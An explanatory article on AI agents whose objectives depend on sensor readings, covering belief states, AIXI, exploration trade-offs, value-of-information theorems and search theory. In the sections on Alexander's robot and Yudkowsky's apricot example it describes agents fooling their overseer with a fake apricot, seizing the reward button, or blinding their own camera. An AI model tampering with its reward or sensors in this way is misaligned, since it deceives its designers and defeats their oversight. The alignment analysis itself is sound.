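# Why agents with sensor-defined objectives look for things they cannot yet observe

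## What does it mean for an objective to be defined by sensor readings?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings through sensors and changes them through actions. Its objective is the rule that scores how well it has done. Some objectives refer to the world, such as the number of apricots on a plate or the warmth of a room. Sensor-defined objectives refer only to sensor readings, such as the figure on a thermometer or the amount of blue in a camera image. An agent with a sensor-defined objective will often still take account of things outside its view, because they affect its later readings. Work on when and how far this happens draws on decision theory, search theory, and AI alignment, which is the problem of building systems that pursue the goals their designers intended.

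Scott Alexander's thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) shows why the word "objective" needs some care. It describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera and analyses the average colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot fires at the matching part of the world, then moves on. An onlooker would say that the robot exists to destroy blue objects. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres ahead. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, without effect. When he fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot starts shooting yellow things. It does nothing to stop the person fitting the lens, because its program contains nothing about lenses. Even if the robot had a side module with human-level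 intelligence that understood what a hologram projector is, the laser would still fire at the hologram.

Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", utility meaning a numerical score over outcomes. That is right for the program as he wrote it, but not for every machine that behaves the same way in ordinary rooms. Suppose engineers had produced the robot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical reward, and had set the reward to go up whenever the robot hit a blue object. It might then be fairer to call the robot "a maximiser, badly designed".

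So it helps to put two redesigned robots beside the original (they are illustrations, not Alexander's). The original follows a rule that readings trigger. The first redesign is an optimiser of readings: it selects actions by their predicted effect on the blue that its camera will register from now on. If it knows what a projector does, it shoots the projector, because that removes the hologram from every later sweep. Its response to the lens depends on the room. Where there is a lot of blue and no yellow, the lens lowers the readings without a shot, and the robot has every reason to leave it on. (One reader of Alexander's essay noted that such a machine might simply laser its own camera.)

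The other redesign optimises the world, selecting actions by their predicted effect on how much blue there is. The lens doesn't change how much blue there is, so this robot corrects for the inversion and fires at what now looks yellow. What it does about the hologram is less clear. Alexander thinks it should destroy the projector, which is right if the goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe. But a surgical robot whose targets are cancer cells marked with blue dye should ignore both the projector and the hologram. An objective about the world has to be specified precisely enough to distinguish these goals, while an objective about readings needs only a threshold on a pixel average, which is a large part of its appeal to engineers.

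### Readings, histories and beliefs

In the formal model, at each time step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reading *o*ₜ, which the literature calls an observation. The record of all actions and readings is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for each history. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) sets this out for AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run but that theorists use as a limiting case. There each reading has two parts, an observation and a real-valued reward, so the agent receives reward by the same route as everything else it perceives. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore has an objective defined by one sensor, the reward channel.

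Readings seldom settle what the world is like. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the case of a robot in a large office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and the wheels sometimes overshoot. Their model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each reading given the action and the state it leads to. The agent never receives the state itself. It keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every possible state of the world, and revises it after every step. For each state *s*′ the new belief is

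*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) · Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*).

The sum updates the old beliefs to account for the action's possible effects (*T*). The factor in front (*O*) then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the reading the agent received. The ∝ sign means the agent finally rescales the results to add up to 1.

Kaelbling and her colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal and gives a distinctive reading, while the other three give identical readings. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. An agent that runs into an end wall stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. It moves east and does not see the goal.

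| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before the reading | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After the reading "no goal" | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, again "no goal" | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The probability for cell 2 illustrates the calculation. Before the reading, the agent can be in cell 2 only if it started in cell 1 and moved successfully, which has probability 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.300. The reading then rules out cell 3, which had probability 0.333. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing 0.300 by 0.667 gives 0.450. Even a blank reading is therefore evidence about where the agent is. After two moves, the agent is fairly confident that it is at the east end, although its sensor has reported a blank cell every time.

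With a belief state, the agent also doesn't need to store its whole past. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief state already contains everything that past actions and readings could add about the present state of the world.

### Scoring the readings or scoring the world

With *T* as the horizon, the number of steps whose score the agent counts, the two kinds of objective differ only in what goes inside the brackets:

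- sensor-defined: *U*(*o*₁, …, *o*_T)
- environmental: *U*(*s*₁, …, *s*_T)

Both agents pick the policy with the highest expected *U*, and both need beliefs about the world to calculate that expectation. This includes the agent scored on readings, because it has to predict its readings and the state of the world produces them. At step *T*, the agent with the sensor-defined objective can compute its score from its own records, while the agent with the environmental objective may never learn how it did.

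The standard POMDP defines its objective by the environment, since its reward depends on the state and the action. An agent can only act on its beliefs, so the solution method averages that reward over the belief state. Kaelbling and her colleagues concede that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that beliefs computed from a correct model match the true probabilities, so the average is the true expected reward. A sensor-defined objective fits the same framework if the state includes the sensor's current reading and the reward depends only on that reading.

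*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) studies a purely sensor-defined objective, a utility function whose only input is the complete, endless sequence of perceptions. If the function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined under some assumptions, one of which the paper describes as possibly implausible. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a utility function over endless histories that has no best policy, because the agent should eventually take a certain action but waiting one more step is always better. Neither problem arises with a finite horizon and finitely many possible readings.

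*Environmental goals*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a reference site that covered alignment, shows why the distinction matters in practice. In its example, the designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed and a signal from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot there. As long as the person presses the button exactly when there is an apricot, the same actions are best under both objectives. The objectives diverge if the agent can make a fake apricot that fools the person, get control of the button, alter the link between the button and its own input, or take over that input directly. A wax apricot and a real one can produce identical readings, so *U*(*o*₁, …, *o*_T) must give them the same score, but *U*(*s*₁, …, *s*_T) can score them differently.

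Yudkowsky also sketches a toy problem that shows why ordinary training does not reveal which objective an agent has learned. Variables *E*₁ to *E*ₙ describe the environment, and *E*₁ represents the apricot on the plate. In an initial phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range that keeps the later variables at zero, and the reward equals *E*₁. Once they widen the range, the agent can get reward more easily without the apricot, by giving the later variables certain non-zero values. Every observation from the first phase fits "get the reward" and "get the apricot" equally well. Yudkowsky presented the problem as untested, but no experiment is needed to show that data from a regime where two objectives agree cannot distinguish them.

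One response is to do without the reward signal and have the designers write the scoring rule themselves. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey objects that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. He considers observation-utility maximisers, agents that apply a utility function to the whole history of actions and observations. Any agent can be described this way. Let *U* be 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 for all others. A maximiser of *U* then behaves exactly like the original agent. Alexander's robot, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it fires whenever the pixel average crosses the threshold. Describing an agent as a maximiser of some function of its history therefore implies nothing about what it will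 do.

The trick works because the history includes the agent's own actions. A function of readings alone is more restrictive because it must give the same score to two actions that lead to the same readings.

A function of the agent's whole history can make the agent act as if it cared about the world, even though the function takes in only what the agent can see. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a function gets the agent no closer to caring about the world, because it leaves out what is going on beyond what the agent sees. That is correct about the function's inputs, but the resulting behaviour can still be the same. For any environmental objective, we can score each history by the expected value of the environmental score given that history. The average of these expectations is the original expected score, so an agent that maximises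 the new function acts just as the environmental agent would. However, the new function must assign little value to a history in which the agent holds a photograph of an apricot up to the camera and the camera then reports an apricot. To do that in general, it needs a built-in model of the world. Yudkowsky's warning is therefore limited to goals that are "simple functions" of an agent's direct inputs. The sensor-defined objectives that produce distinctive behaviour are those that take the readings at face value.

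Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger make the point more systematically in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. They assume a boundary between agent and environment and distinguish four types of thing: environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. An action changes the environment, the environment produces an observation, the observation updates the agent's internal state, and the internal state determines the next action. A utility function can be defined over any of the four types. A paperclip maximiser values environmental states. A video-game agent that values seeing a high score values observations, as does a machine that tries to build itself a perfect virtual reality. "Happiness bot" values its own internal state, and "twitch-bot" values only the action of twitching. In these terms, a sensor-defined objective is observation-based and an environmental one is environment-based.

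Some agents are hard to classify. A thermostat could be an observation-based agent whose target is a certain reading, but each of its readings corresponds to exactly one internal state, so "internal-based" describes it just as simply. Wei Dai raised a harder case in the discussion under Alexander's essay. His robot plans ahead, but it models the world as a flat grid of cells with intrinsic colours and assigns negative utility to the existence of blue cells. The real world is not such a grid, so it is unclear what the robot's goal is. One reply was that the robot could reach its goal equally well by altering its camera, unless some term in the utility function requires the grid to match reality. On that interpretation, the objective is about the contents of the robot's model, even though its author wrote it about the world.

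An agent's behaviour rarely shows whether its objective is defined by sensor readings. Xu and Hubinger imagine Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. She could also be described as caring only about her observations, if she gives a terrible score to observing herself enter the simulation. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and Xu and Hubinger prefer the first because it needs less fine-tuning. They add that an observation-based agent that does not know it can fool its sensors will act just like an environment-based one, so the difference may show only in more capable agents. The training signal does not determine the type of objective either, because many different agents do equally well on a given reward, and which of them training produces depends on the biases of the training process. Whether an objective is sensor-defined therefore depends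 on the mechanism that computes the score, and finding out may require examining the agent's internals.

The boundary between agent and environment is a simplification, as Xu and Hubinger admit, because a real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment. In agents built on language models, though, engineers do build a boundary. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "Cartesian agency" for attaching a text-predicting core to a separate runtime of tools and orchestration.

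### What the agent cannot currently observe

Most obviously, things can be out of the sensors' range. The office robot's camera does not reach the next corridor, and Alexander's robot detects nothing behind its turret until the sweep comes round. The robots can bring such things into view just by moving or turning.

Other things are within range but hidden. The three plain cells of the corridor give identical readings, so an agent in one of them cannot tell which it is in, however long it looks around. Similarly, a fixed camera cannot distinguish a wax apricot from a real one. Only a different test, such as cutting the apricot open, would do that.

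Sensors cannot observe the future, so the agent predicts it, using the transition probabilities in its model to work out which states could follow from the present one under each action. For a sensor-defined objective, future states matter more than anything else the agent cannot observe, because the agent can affect only the part of its score that comes from readings it has not yet received.

Facts about how the score is produced are easier to overlook. If the designers write *U* into the agent and the agent can inspect it, the agent knows the scoring rule. If the score arrives as a reward signal, the agent has to infer the rule, as it does other hidden features of the world. Yudkowsky's agent receives a button press and has to infer that a person is pressing the button, what that person can see, and what they count as an apricot. Alexander supposes that his intelligent robot has no access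 to its own source code and can learn about itself only by watching what it does. It might well conclude that its mission is to rid the world of blue, and nothing it does in ordinary rooms would contradict that. The contrary evidence comes from unusual cases, when the robot keeps shooting the hologram but leaves the projector alone, or shoots yellow things when looking through the lens.

A belief state can cover all of these, but only for possibilities that the agent's model includes. Kaelbling and her colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world works, which real agents do not have. Wei Dai's robot gives no probability to holograms because its model is a grid of coloured cells, which cannot represent a projector. The robot could be unsure whether the next cell is blue and go to check, but it could not set out to look for the projector.

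## Why would such an agent act on things its sensors do not show?

An agent with a sensor-defined objective gets no points for anything that its sensors never register. It may still have good reason to go and find such things, or to change them. The argument has four steps:

1. The score counts future readings, so the agent's present choice matters only through the readings that follow it.
2. The state of the world causes those readings, and the agent cannot currently observe all of that state.
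3. An agent that chooses actions by their predicted effect on its readings therefore needs predictions that take the hidden parts into account.
4. Some actions bring a hidden part within range of the sensors, or alter it. If the agent expects such an action to add more to its later readings than it costs, it takes the action.

An agent can act on things its sensors do not show without being curious or caring about them. For example, the redesigned robot shoots the grey projector even though the projector itself adds no blue to the camera image.

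The argument requires an agent with a horizon beyond the present step, a memory, a model that includes things it cannot see, and at least one action that changes what it will sense. It also requires an objective that rewards high readings, since one that rewards low readings can favour looking away.

### Two rooms

To make the trade-off exact, suppose an agent has *T* steps and scores one point each time its sensor registers a flash of light. In the room where it starts, a flash comes with probability 0.2 at each step. Two steps away is another room, which the agent cannot see into. With probability *p* that room is rich, and a flash comes with probability 0.8 at each step. Otherwise it is empty and no flash ever comes. There are no flashes on the way. On arrival the agent sees which kind of room it is in, and it can walk back in two steps.

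Staying put scores 0.2*T* on average. An agent that goes spends two steps walking. If the room is rich, it then collects 0.8 for each of the remaining *T* − 2 steps. If the room is empty, it walks back and collects 0.2 for each of the *T* − 4 steps still left (taking *T* to be at least 4). The expected score from going is therefore

0.8*p*(*T* − 2) + 0.2(1 − *p*)(*T* − 4),

and this is higher than 0.2*T* when

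*p* > 0.8 / (0.6*T* − 0.8).

The numerator is the penalty for a wasted trip, four steps of walking at 0.2 each. The denominator is the difference in score between finding a rich room and finding an empty one. The denominator grows with *T* while the numerator stays the same, so an agent with more time will investigate less likely possibilities.

| Steps (*T*) | *p* needed to go, if the agent can come back | *p* needed to go, if it must remain there |
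|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | never goes | never goes |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.3125 |
| 100 | 0.0135 | 0.255 |

When *T* = 10 and *p* = 0.2, staying scores 2.0, going to the hidden room and remaining there whatever the agent finds scores 1.28, and going with the option to return scores 2.24. The hidden room has fewer flashes per step on average than the visible one (0.16 against 0.2), but the agent still does best by going there because it will leave if the room turns out to be empty.

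The last column of the table shows how much depends on being able to respond. An agent that has to remain wherever it goes needs *p* to be above 0.25*T*/(*T* − 2), which never falls below 0.25 however long the horizon. For an agent that can come back, the threshold falls towards zero. (When looking costs nothing at all, it cannot lower the expected score of an agent that is free to ignore what it sees.)

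With this sensor-defined objective, the agent travels only because it has to be present for a flash to count. If the score counted flashes wherever they occurred, the agent would have no reason to move, because walking does not change how many flashes there are.

Objectives about the world often produce the same trade-off, though. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Shani, 2024) describes a robot that has to cross ground that may be unstable. It can take time to scan the ground and then move fast over the stable parts, or skip the scan and move slowly. The better choice depends on how likely unstable ground is, how long the scan takes and how bad it is to cross an unstable patch. The robot's objective is to reach a place as efficiently as possible, and it scans for the same reason that the agent in the example walks to the other room.

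### What the agent has to represent

Step 3 does not imply that every agent that is good at getting high readings must have a full picture of the world that produces those readings.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that comes close to this in *General agents contain world models*. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, and assume that the agent's probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. They prove that one can use such an agent's choices to work out the probability *P* of every transition in its environment, with an error of at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, for example, no estimate is off by more than 0.075. An agent this capable must therefore have learned how its environment works, whatever its internal design.

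But the theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops that assumption and recovers a similar result. The goals still refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, the agent would not need to know the underlying world to be optimal. In the extreme case, where every state gives the same reading and the agent is scored on its readings, nothing the agent learned about the world could improve its score.

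For a sensor-defined objective, step 3 holds only for hidden facts that affect readings the agent could bring about. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a result that fits this case better, because it is about predicting readings. The agent has to bet on whether a given sequence of actions will produce certain readings. Suppose two different histories end in the same reading, but the outcome has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the histories has to bet the same way after both. If the histories are equally common, its average success rate is 50% whichever way it bets, which is 37.5% below the best possible rate of 80%. An agent with a higher average success rate must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

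As Nayebi stresses, the result applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test. An agent with a single fixed objective faces fewer tests than one that has to bet on everything. In the two-room example with ten steps left, the agent only needs to be right about whether *p* is above 0.154, not about its exact value.

The agent can act on a prediction such as "after two steps this way, there is a one in five chance of frequent flashes" without having anything we would recognise as the concept of a room. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model need only capture the properties of the world that matter for its purpose. The agent's predictions could come from a belief state over hidden rooms or from a table of predicted readings, and in either case it will go down the corridor.

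### AIXI

AIXI, whose readings combine an observation with a reward, is the purest case of an agent that explores for the sake of later input. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses the word "percept" for such a combined reading. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule by which AIXI chooses its action at step *k*, where *m* is the last step it counts. With the thing that each operator ranges over in brackets, it is

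*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] · Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

The formula is easiest to follow from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs percepts, so it is a complete hypothesis about the environment, including whatever the agent has not yet seen. The last sum includes only programs that would have produced exactly the percepts in question. A program of ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), which halves with each extra bit. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs inconsistent with its history. The square brackets contain the total future reward, which is all that AIXI maximises.

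AIXI explores because its formula alternates "max" and "Σ", even though no term rewards information. Between any two choices of action, the formula sums over what the agent might perceive, so the agent makes each later choice using what it has perceived so far. If all the maximisations came first, AIXI would have to fix its whole plan in advance. It would then be like the agent that has to remain in the hidden room, which can expect 1.28 points instead of 2.24.

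We can put AIXI in the two-room example by supposing that the programs that fit its history come in pairs that differ only in the hidden room, and that the program with a rich room is always two bits longer than the one with an empty room. The rich version then has a quarter of the empty version's weight, so *p* is 0.2. With ten steps left, AIXI goes to look. If the difference were three bits, *p* would be 0.111 and it would stay. With a hundred steps left, it would go even if the difference were six bits.

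Demski and Garrabrant write that caring about future reward "may lead to exploring for value of information". "May" is right, since AIXI stays at home when *p* is too low. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI starts out highly uncertain about both the reward function and how its environment behaves. Finding out what earns points is therefore as good a reason for it to experiment as finding out what is behind a door.

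Some agents seek information for its own sake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one called BayesExp, which Lattimore defined in 2013. It normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, but it switches to gathering information for a while whenever the information it could gain exceeds a certain threshold. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time, so if the agent ran forever, it would eventually check the hidden room even if doing so did not increase its expected reward. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents this as a remedy for AIXI's sub-optimal exploration. AIXI's exploration is sub-optimal compared with that of an agent that already knows the true environment, but it is optimal given AIXI's own beliefs.

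### Taking the conditions away

If the horizon is only two steps, the agent in the example never leaves, even if it is certain that the other room is rich, because it would arrive just as its score stopped counting. An agent with a short horizon may still act on hidden things, however. Suppose the other room were behind a curtain, and the agent could open the curtain and collect that room's flashes within a single step. Even an agent that counted only one step would open it if 0.8*p* were greater than 0.2, though it would never give up readings now for better ones later.

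An agent like this also has much less need for a model. Richens and colleagues consider goals that the agent must reach immediately after its first action. They prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal for all such goals put no limits on what the transition probabilities might be. Nayebi reaches the same conclusion about purely short-sighted goals.

Experiments on the horizon, meaning how far ahead an agent counts reward, give less clear results. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents built on a small pretrained language model to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring. In one task, the agent repeatedly chose among three options, each of which gave a reward with its own unknown probability. It kept trying different options even when it was made to ignore everything after its present choice, with no appreciable loss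 of reward. The researchers had expected exploration to need a long horizon.

Their explanation is that the network's estimates vary from one context to the next, almost as if it were drawing at random from the range of plausible payoffs. Picking whichever option looks best on such a draw is an exploration method called Thompson sampling. They describe this explanation as an empirical suggestion without an established theory behind it. If they are right, the agent gained information from its choices without making them for that purpose, so the result does not contradict the argument from future readings. But it does mean that exploratory behaviour alone is poor evidence of a long horizon. On the grid, where finding the goal takes several moves in a row, an agent that ignored later episodes but still looked ahead within each one scored 0.408, compared with 0.670 for an agent that took later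 episodes into account.

An agent with its original horizon and sensors but no memory must act on its current reading alone. If the corridor between the rooms looks the same in both directions, the agent must take the same action every time it is there. If that action is to walk towards the hidden room, it can never get home, because it turns round whenever it re-enters the corridor. It therefore has to choose between 2.0 points for staying and 1.28 for going without being able to return. It stays, and would go only if *p* were above 0.3125.

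*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar situation. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version of the world, the "up" and "down" controls work normally. In the other, they are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals which version the agent is in, so it has to try one of the arms and remember what happened. The paper proves that any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must have different memory contents at the fork in one version than in the other, whatever form its memory takes.

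In their experiment, agents with memory reached the correct end in 75% to 88% of trials. Always committing to one arm would have succeeded half the time, but the agent without memory succeeded in only 19% of trials because contradictory training signals kept it from committing to either arm at the fork. To check what the networks had stored, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each network's internal state. The classifier did no better than chance when the agent first reached the fork. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier's accuracy was 97% or more for the networks with memory and still 50% for the one without. A network with a recurrent memory reached only 78% success even when the researchers told it which version it was in, so part of the shortfall is probably due to the difficulty of training such networks.

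Rentschler and Roberts found a similar collapse when they reduced how much of its history the agent could read. On the three-option task, the score was 0.547 with a window of 64 tokens (the units the network reads) and about zero with 32. On the grid, it fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256. But they measured exploration mainly by reward, so a low score could mean either that the agent didn't look or that it looked and then forgot what it found.

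They also varied how long the hidden facts stay true, which the four-step argument leaves unstated. When the payout probabilities lasted for 30 episodes on average, the three-option agent scored 0.704. When they changed after every episode, it scored 0.043, which is indistinguishable from random choice. Similarly, if the hidden room in the two-room example were randomly reset to rich or not rich at every step, the agent could not use what it saw on arrival to predict later steps. The threshold at *T* = 10 would then rise from 0.154 to 0.3125, the same as if the agent could not come back.

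If the agent's model leaves out the hidden room, *p* is effectively zero, and no horizon is long enough to make the trip worthwhile. Wei Dai's robot has this problem because its model, a flat grid of coloured cells, leaves out the projector. An agent may also have the right model but plan badly with it. Shani discusses a popular shortcut that values a belief by averaging what each possible state would be worth to an agent that knew it was in that state. Shani uses these values to guide a more careful search. An agent that relied on them directly, looking one step ahead, would stay at home with *T* = 10 and *p* = 0.2. It would value staying at 2.76 and setting out at 2.56, because under the shortcut the agent is treated as if it will know what is in the hidden room after one more step, without going there. It would make the same mistake at every step and finish with an average of 2.0.

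Finally, suppose the door is locked. The agent may be certain that the other room is rich in flashes, but that knowledge doesn't change what it does if none of its actions can affect whether it senses them. An action can affect what the agent senses without bringing the hidden thing into view, however. If a lever in the starting room opened shutters in the locked one, and open shutters let more flashes reach the agent's sensor, the agent would pull the lever without ever finding out what was on the other side.

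## How much is it worth to look, and where?

The rule that a free look cannot lower an agent's expected score is a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone of decision theory. To state it exactly, suppose an agent with belief *b* has to choose one action *a*, which pays *u*(*a*, *s*) if the state of the world is *s*. If it chooses at once, the most it can expect is

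*V*(*b*) = max(*a*) Σₛ *b*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Alternatively, it can wait for a signal *x*, which changes its belief to *b*ₓ, and then choose. Before the signal arrives, the expected value of waiting is E[*V*(*b*ₓ)], the average of *V*(*b*ₓ) over the signals it might receive. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) defines the value of information as the difference E[*V*(*b*ₓ)] − *V*(*b*). By Good's theorem, this difference is never negative.

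The proof is short. Let *a*₀ be the best action under the original belief. After any signal *a*₀ is still available, so the best action by then is at least as good:

*V*(*b*ₓ) ≥ Σₛ *b*ₓ(*s*) *u*(*a*₀, *s*).

We now average both sides over the possible signals. For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the average of *b*ₓ(*s*) is its current belief, *b*(*s*). *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) works through this step in detail. The right-hand side therefore averages to Σₛ *b*(*s*) *u*(*a*₀, *s*), which is *V*(*b*).

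Suppose a lamp stands in alcove A with probability 0.7 and in alcove B with probability 0.3, and the agent scores one point for naming the right alcove. Without a sensor, it names A and expects 0.7 points. Now suppose it has a free sensor that names the right alcove 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates A, the agent's belief in A rises to 0.90. If the sensor indicates B, its belief in A falls to 0.37 and it names B instead. The agent now expects 0.8 points, so the sensor is worth 0.1 points.

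A sensor that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing to this agent. Even when it indicates B, A is still the likelier alcove (0.56 to 0.44), so the agent names A whatever the sensor indicates. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that a signal has zero value exactly when an action that was best beforehand stays best after every possible signal. Such a signal may still change the agent's belief a good deal.

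### When the look is part of the score

Good's theorem assumes that the signal is free, that the agent updates by conditioning on the signal and then chooses the best action for its new belief, and that looking does not itself change the payoffs. An agent that expects to choose badly later may have good reason not to look.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* gives the formal conditions as act-state independence, dynamic consistency and countably additive proper priors. An ordinary probability distribution over finitely many states always meets the last condition. Act-state independence fails when the agent's actions change the probabilities of the states. More information can then lower expected utility, as Brian Skyrms showed for strategic games in 1984. For example, a card player who peeks at the next card may end up worse off if the others notice and fold.

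The theorem can fail for sensor-defined objectives even without opponents, because the reading that informs the agent also counts toward its score. Suppose glare fills exactly one of two corridors, A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. The agent must walk *T* steps through one of them and cannot turn back. It loses a point each time its camera registers glare. A peephole by the entrance shows corridor A, and using it takes no time or energy.

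An agent that doesn't look takes corridor B and expects to lose 0.3*T*. An agent that looks has a 0.7 chance of registering glare immediately, but then knows which corridor is clear and loses nothing more. Looking therefore changes the expected score by −0.7 + 0.3*T*. On a two-step walk, it lowers the expected score by 0.1, even though it takes no time or energy. On a three-step walk, it raises the expected score by 0.2.

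In general, if neither looking nor waiting changes the world, and waiting teaches the agent nothing, the advantage of looking over waiting is

(E[*u*(*o*) | look] − E[*u*(*o*) | wait]) + (E[*V*(*b*ₒ)] − *V*(*b*)),

where *u*(*o*) is the score for the reading *o* and *b*ₒ is the belief after it. The first bracket is the direct effect of the look on the score. The second is its effect on later choices, which by Good's theorem is never negative. The direct effect can have either sign.

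Reversing the sign of the objective changes the direct effect of looking but not the value of the information. An agent that gains a point whenever it registers glare gets +0.7 + 0.3*T* from the same peephole, where 0.7 is the direct effect, now a bonus instead of a penalty, and 0.3*T* is the value of the information. This agent would look even if it already knew what was there or had no later choice to make.

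The direct effect also determines which peephole the agent prefers. Because glare fills either corridor A or corridor B, looking into either one gives the agent the same information, but the chance of registering glare in B is only 0.3. The agent that loses points for glare therefore prefers to look into B, and the agent that gains points prefers A. An agent with an environmental objective, such as keeping a cargo of photographic film out of the glare, gains 0.3*T* from either peephole, so it has no preference.

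We could reasonably treat the 0.7 as a penalty for looking instead. Good's theorem would still hold, because it covers only looks that carry no penalty. But unlike battery use, this penalty depends on what the agent sees, and for some objectives it is negative.

### Which of two looks is more informative?

David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, compares two signals, whereas Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. One signal is at least as informative as another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, where the noise does not depend on the state of the world. For example, flipping a random quarter of the 80% sensor's reports reproduces the 65% sensor, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Blackwell proved that this relation holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever its beliefs and payoffs, does at least as well with the first signal as with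 the second.

Having no signal is the noisiest version of any signal, so Good's inequality follows. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) derives it this way for an agent that acts on selected parts of its history, showing that adding more of the history never lowers the value the agent can expect.

However, Blackwell's ranking is only partial. Suppose a camera misses the lamp half the time even when it points at the right alcove. Then a look into A and a look into B cannot be ranked, because no amount of added noise turns either into the other. Which one the agent should prefer depends on its beliefs and on what it wants the information for. Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the agent gets no reward from the signal itself. This assumption fails for the glare-avoiding agent, which would prefer a completely fogged peephole to a clear one when it has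 two steps to walk.

### Dividing a search between places

The best-developed theory of where to look comes from naval warfare. According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026), it began with B. O. Koopman's work in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War. Lawrence Stone and others later extended it, and it underlies the US Coast Guard's search-and-rescue planning system.

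A searcher has a fixed amount of effort and believes that the target is in place *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. If each look at the right place finds the target with probability *q*, independently of earlier looks, then *n* looks all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls exponentially with *n*. Measuring effort *z* in suitable units, the probability that the target is in place *i* and that the searcher finds it there is

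*p*ᵢ(1 − *e*^(−*z*ᵢ)).

A little more effort in place *i* raises the total at the rate *p*ᵢ*e*^(−*z*ᵢ). If that rate were higher in one searched place than in another, moving some effort to the first would raise the total. The best split therefore makes *p*ᵢ*e*^(−*z*ᵢ) equal in every place the searcher looks, and leaves out every place where *p*ᵢ is below that common value.

Before rescaling, *p*ᵢ*e*^(−*z*ᵢ) is also the probability that the target is in place *i* after the search has failed to find it. Under this rule, the searcher therefore searches the most likely place until failure has made it no more likely than the next one, then divides effort to keep the two equally likely. Because finding the target ends the search, the searcher can plan all of it in advance, basing each step on what it will believe if it has found nothing by then.

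Suppose a target is in one of two places, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The searcher puts all effort into the more likely place until total effort reaches ln(7/3), or about 0.85. By then, the probability that the target is there and still unfound has fallen to 0.3, the same as for the other place. The searcher then splits any further effort equally between the two.

| Total effort | Effort in first place | Effort in second place | Detection, best split | Detection, all in first | Detection, even split |
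|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.444 | 0.442 | 0.393 |
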